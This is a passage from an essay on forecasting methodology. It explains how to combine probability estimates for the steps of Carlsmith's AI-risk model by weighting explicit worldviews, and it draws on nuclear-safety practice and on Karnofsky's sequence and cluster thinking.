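One solution is to separate the worldviews from the people. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 44% in the pessimistic worldview and 0.4% in the optimistic one, but one gives the pessimistic worldview a weight of 80% and the other gives it 10%. The ordinary mean of their weights is 45%, which makes the risk 20%. The geometric mean of the odds gives a weight of 40%, which makes the risk 18%. Once the worldviews are explicit, the choice of average hardly matters in this example.

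### When each side is right about something

The strongest reason to average step by step is that Aida might be right about some steps and Bjorn about others. Researchers who understand alignment well may be naive about politics. For example, the superforecasters could be right about takeover and Carlsmith about how likely people are to build dangerous systems.

But some steps may depend on the same question, so being "right about some steps" doesn't have to mean a separate coin flip for every step. The table shows what happens if the six steps depend on fewer than six questions and Aida and Bjorn are equally likely to be right about each question.

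| Number of separate questions | Steps that depend on each question | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 47% |
| 2 | 3 | 24% |
| 3 | 2 | 12% |
| 6 | 1 | 2.6% |

If optimists and pessimists disagree about even two unrelated questions, perhaps one about technology and one about society, the estimated risk halves. So a person who thinks each side is partly right has a good reason to report much less than 47%, but they would need six unrelated questions to justify 2.6%.

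They should also allow for being wrong about how the steps are grouped. If there is a 10% chance that a single question decides all six steps and a 90% chance that the steps are separate, the risk is 10% of 47% plus 90% of 2.6%, or 7.1%. That 10% chance nearly triples the estimate, so it is hard to defend the lowest figure by arguing only that the steps are probably independent.

### The precedent from nuclear power

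Nuclear engineers settled a version of this question decades ago. In 1981, George Apostolakis and Stanley Kaplan warned that analysts were underestimating some accident risks by treating the failure rates of identical parts as separate unknowns.

The error can be much larger than in the earlier example with two valves. Analysts often describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. If there is a 5% chance that the true rate is more than ten times the median, the average probability that two identical valves both fail is about seven times the square of the average failure rate. With three valves, the average probability that all three fail is about 360 times the cube of that rate.

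The standard remedy is a simulation in which a computer draws one possible failure rate, uses it for every valve of that design, and calculates the chance of an accident. It repeats this thousands of times and averages the results. Bates's simulation of AI risk instead drew each step's estimate from a different person.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks for mean values in its guidance on using risk estimates in licensing decisions. It describes this kind of full simulation as the best way to account for shared uncertainty. Plant operators may use a simpler calculation if they can show that the shared uncertainty is unimportant. For AI risk, a similar rule would require anyone who multiplies averages to show that the steps share little uncertainty.

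The nuclear case differs from AI risk in important ways, however. Engineers know which valves share a design, and they have records of how often valves fail. Their simulations also draw separate failure rates for unrelated parts, such as a valve and a diesel generator. Alignment and government policy look more like a valve and a generator than like two identical valves. Forecasters can follow the nuclear calculation if the steps in an AI risk estimate share an unknown, but they need other evidence to show that the steps do.

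### Estimating the risk one worldview at a time

A forecaster can follow the engineers' method without a computer. They write down a few worldviews, estimate the probability of every step within each one, multiply those probabilities to get a total for each worldview, and average the totals using the weights they give the worldviews. The worldviews should be claims that could turn out true or false, and the list should cover every possibility, which usually means including "none of these". Within each worldview, the estimate for each step still needs to be conditional on the earlier steps.

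The table shows an invented example using three of Carlsmith's steps.

| Worldview | Weight | Alignment is much harder | Serious damage | Disempowerment | Total risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard and AI improves suddenly | 20% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| Alignment is hard, but AI improves slowly and governments respond well | 25% | 70% | 60% | 15% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
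| Alignment is manageable | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| None of these | 15% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| All worldviews | 100% | 43.5% | 56.5% | 28.3% | | 14.2% |

The total risk is 14.2%. Multiplying the three averages in the bottom row would give 6.9%, less than half as much.

The table also shows that most of the risk comes from the first row, so this forecaster should care a lot about whether AI will improve suddenly. A reader who gives that row 5% and moves the other 15 points to "alignment is manageable" can work out that their own estimate should be 5.6%. They couldn't do this with a single published total, or even with a list of average probabilities for the steps.

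This method combines two styles of thinking that Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. He defined sequence thinking as using one model of the world, making a best guess about each question, and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking, as he defined it, means looking at a decision from several perspectives, working out what to do under each one, and giving less weight to the less reliable ones.

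One of Karnofsky's examples of sequence thinking is an argument for cryonics by the economist Robin Hanson, which multiplies ten probabilities of between 50% and 80%. Karnofsky worried that the calculation would be badly wrong if just one of them should have been 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had left out an unlikely condition. Either mistake would make the product too high, the opposite of the error that concerned Yudkowsky. Karnofsky still valued sequence thinking because it makes assumptions explicit and can lead to surprising conclusions that turn out to be right.

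Estimating the steps within a worldview is sequence thinking, and weighing the worldviews against each other is closer to cluster thinking. But Karnofsky recommended cluster thinking for making decisions, and said it often doesn't produce a definite belief about anything else. He also wanted to limit the influence of any uncertain argument, however large the numbers in it. A charity's supporters might claim that its goal is 200 billion times as important as another's, and that claim would dominate an ordinary average. But because probabilities can't exceed 100%, a worldview with a 20% weight can add at most 20 percentage points to the average probability of catastrophe.

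In 2023 a team built an interactive version of Carlsmith's model to balance several views. Users could choose how much to trust each of his reviewers, add their own estimates, and include broader considerations such as the poor record of past predictions of doom. The team noticed that adding uncertainty about the steps lowered the median risk in Carlsmith's model and hardly changed the mean, but would raise the median in a model that lists the requirements for survival.

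They were unsure which kind of list was better, and proposed running an optimistic and a pessimistic model side by side. Participants in a later workshop agreed that Carlsmith's list was biased towards optimism, but didn't think switching to one biased towards pessimism was the answer. The published version included only Carlsmith's list, though, and treated uncertainty about each step as independent, so it balanced several opinions without linking the steps through a shared worldview.

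Averaging two models' final estimates also makes the result depend heavily on their weights. If the optimistic model gives 5% and the pessimistic one gives 75%, equal weights produce 40%, and shifting 10 points of weight between them changes the result by 7 points. In the table above, moving 10 points from "alignment is manageable" to the first row raises the risk from 14% to 20%. These weights are guesses, but a step-by-step estimate contains the same guesses, hidden inside each average.

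The choice of worldviews is somewhat arbitrary too. Splitting one into several versions shouldn't change the total risk if the versions share its weight and their risks average to the original figure. But someone who lists three pessimistic worldviews and one optimistic one may give them all similar weights without noticing that pessimism now has about 75% of the weight. Merging worldviews can bring back the averaging error. If the forecaster in the table combined the first two rows and averaged their probabilities for each step, the total risk would fall from 14.2% to 11.8%.

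Some views won't fit any row. The superforecasters, who worried mainly about the early steps, come closest to the second row, but they also doubted that permanently losing power to AI would be a catastrophe. A forecaster could add a row for every combination of views, but six yes-or-no questions would need 64 rows. It is more practical to choose the two or three questions that affect the most steps and leave the rest as ordinary uncertainty within each row.

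Someone who can't justify any weights could report only the range of estimates. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss such rules, which represent a group's opinion by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For the table above, the range would be 0.4% to 57.6%. Reporting a range avoids inventing weights, but it gives little help to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.
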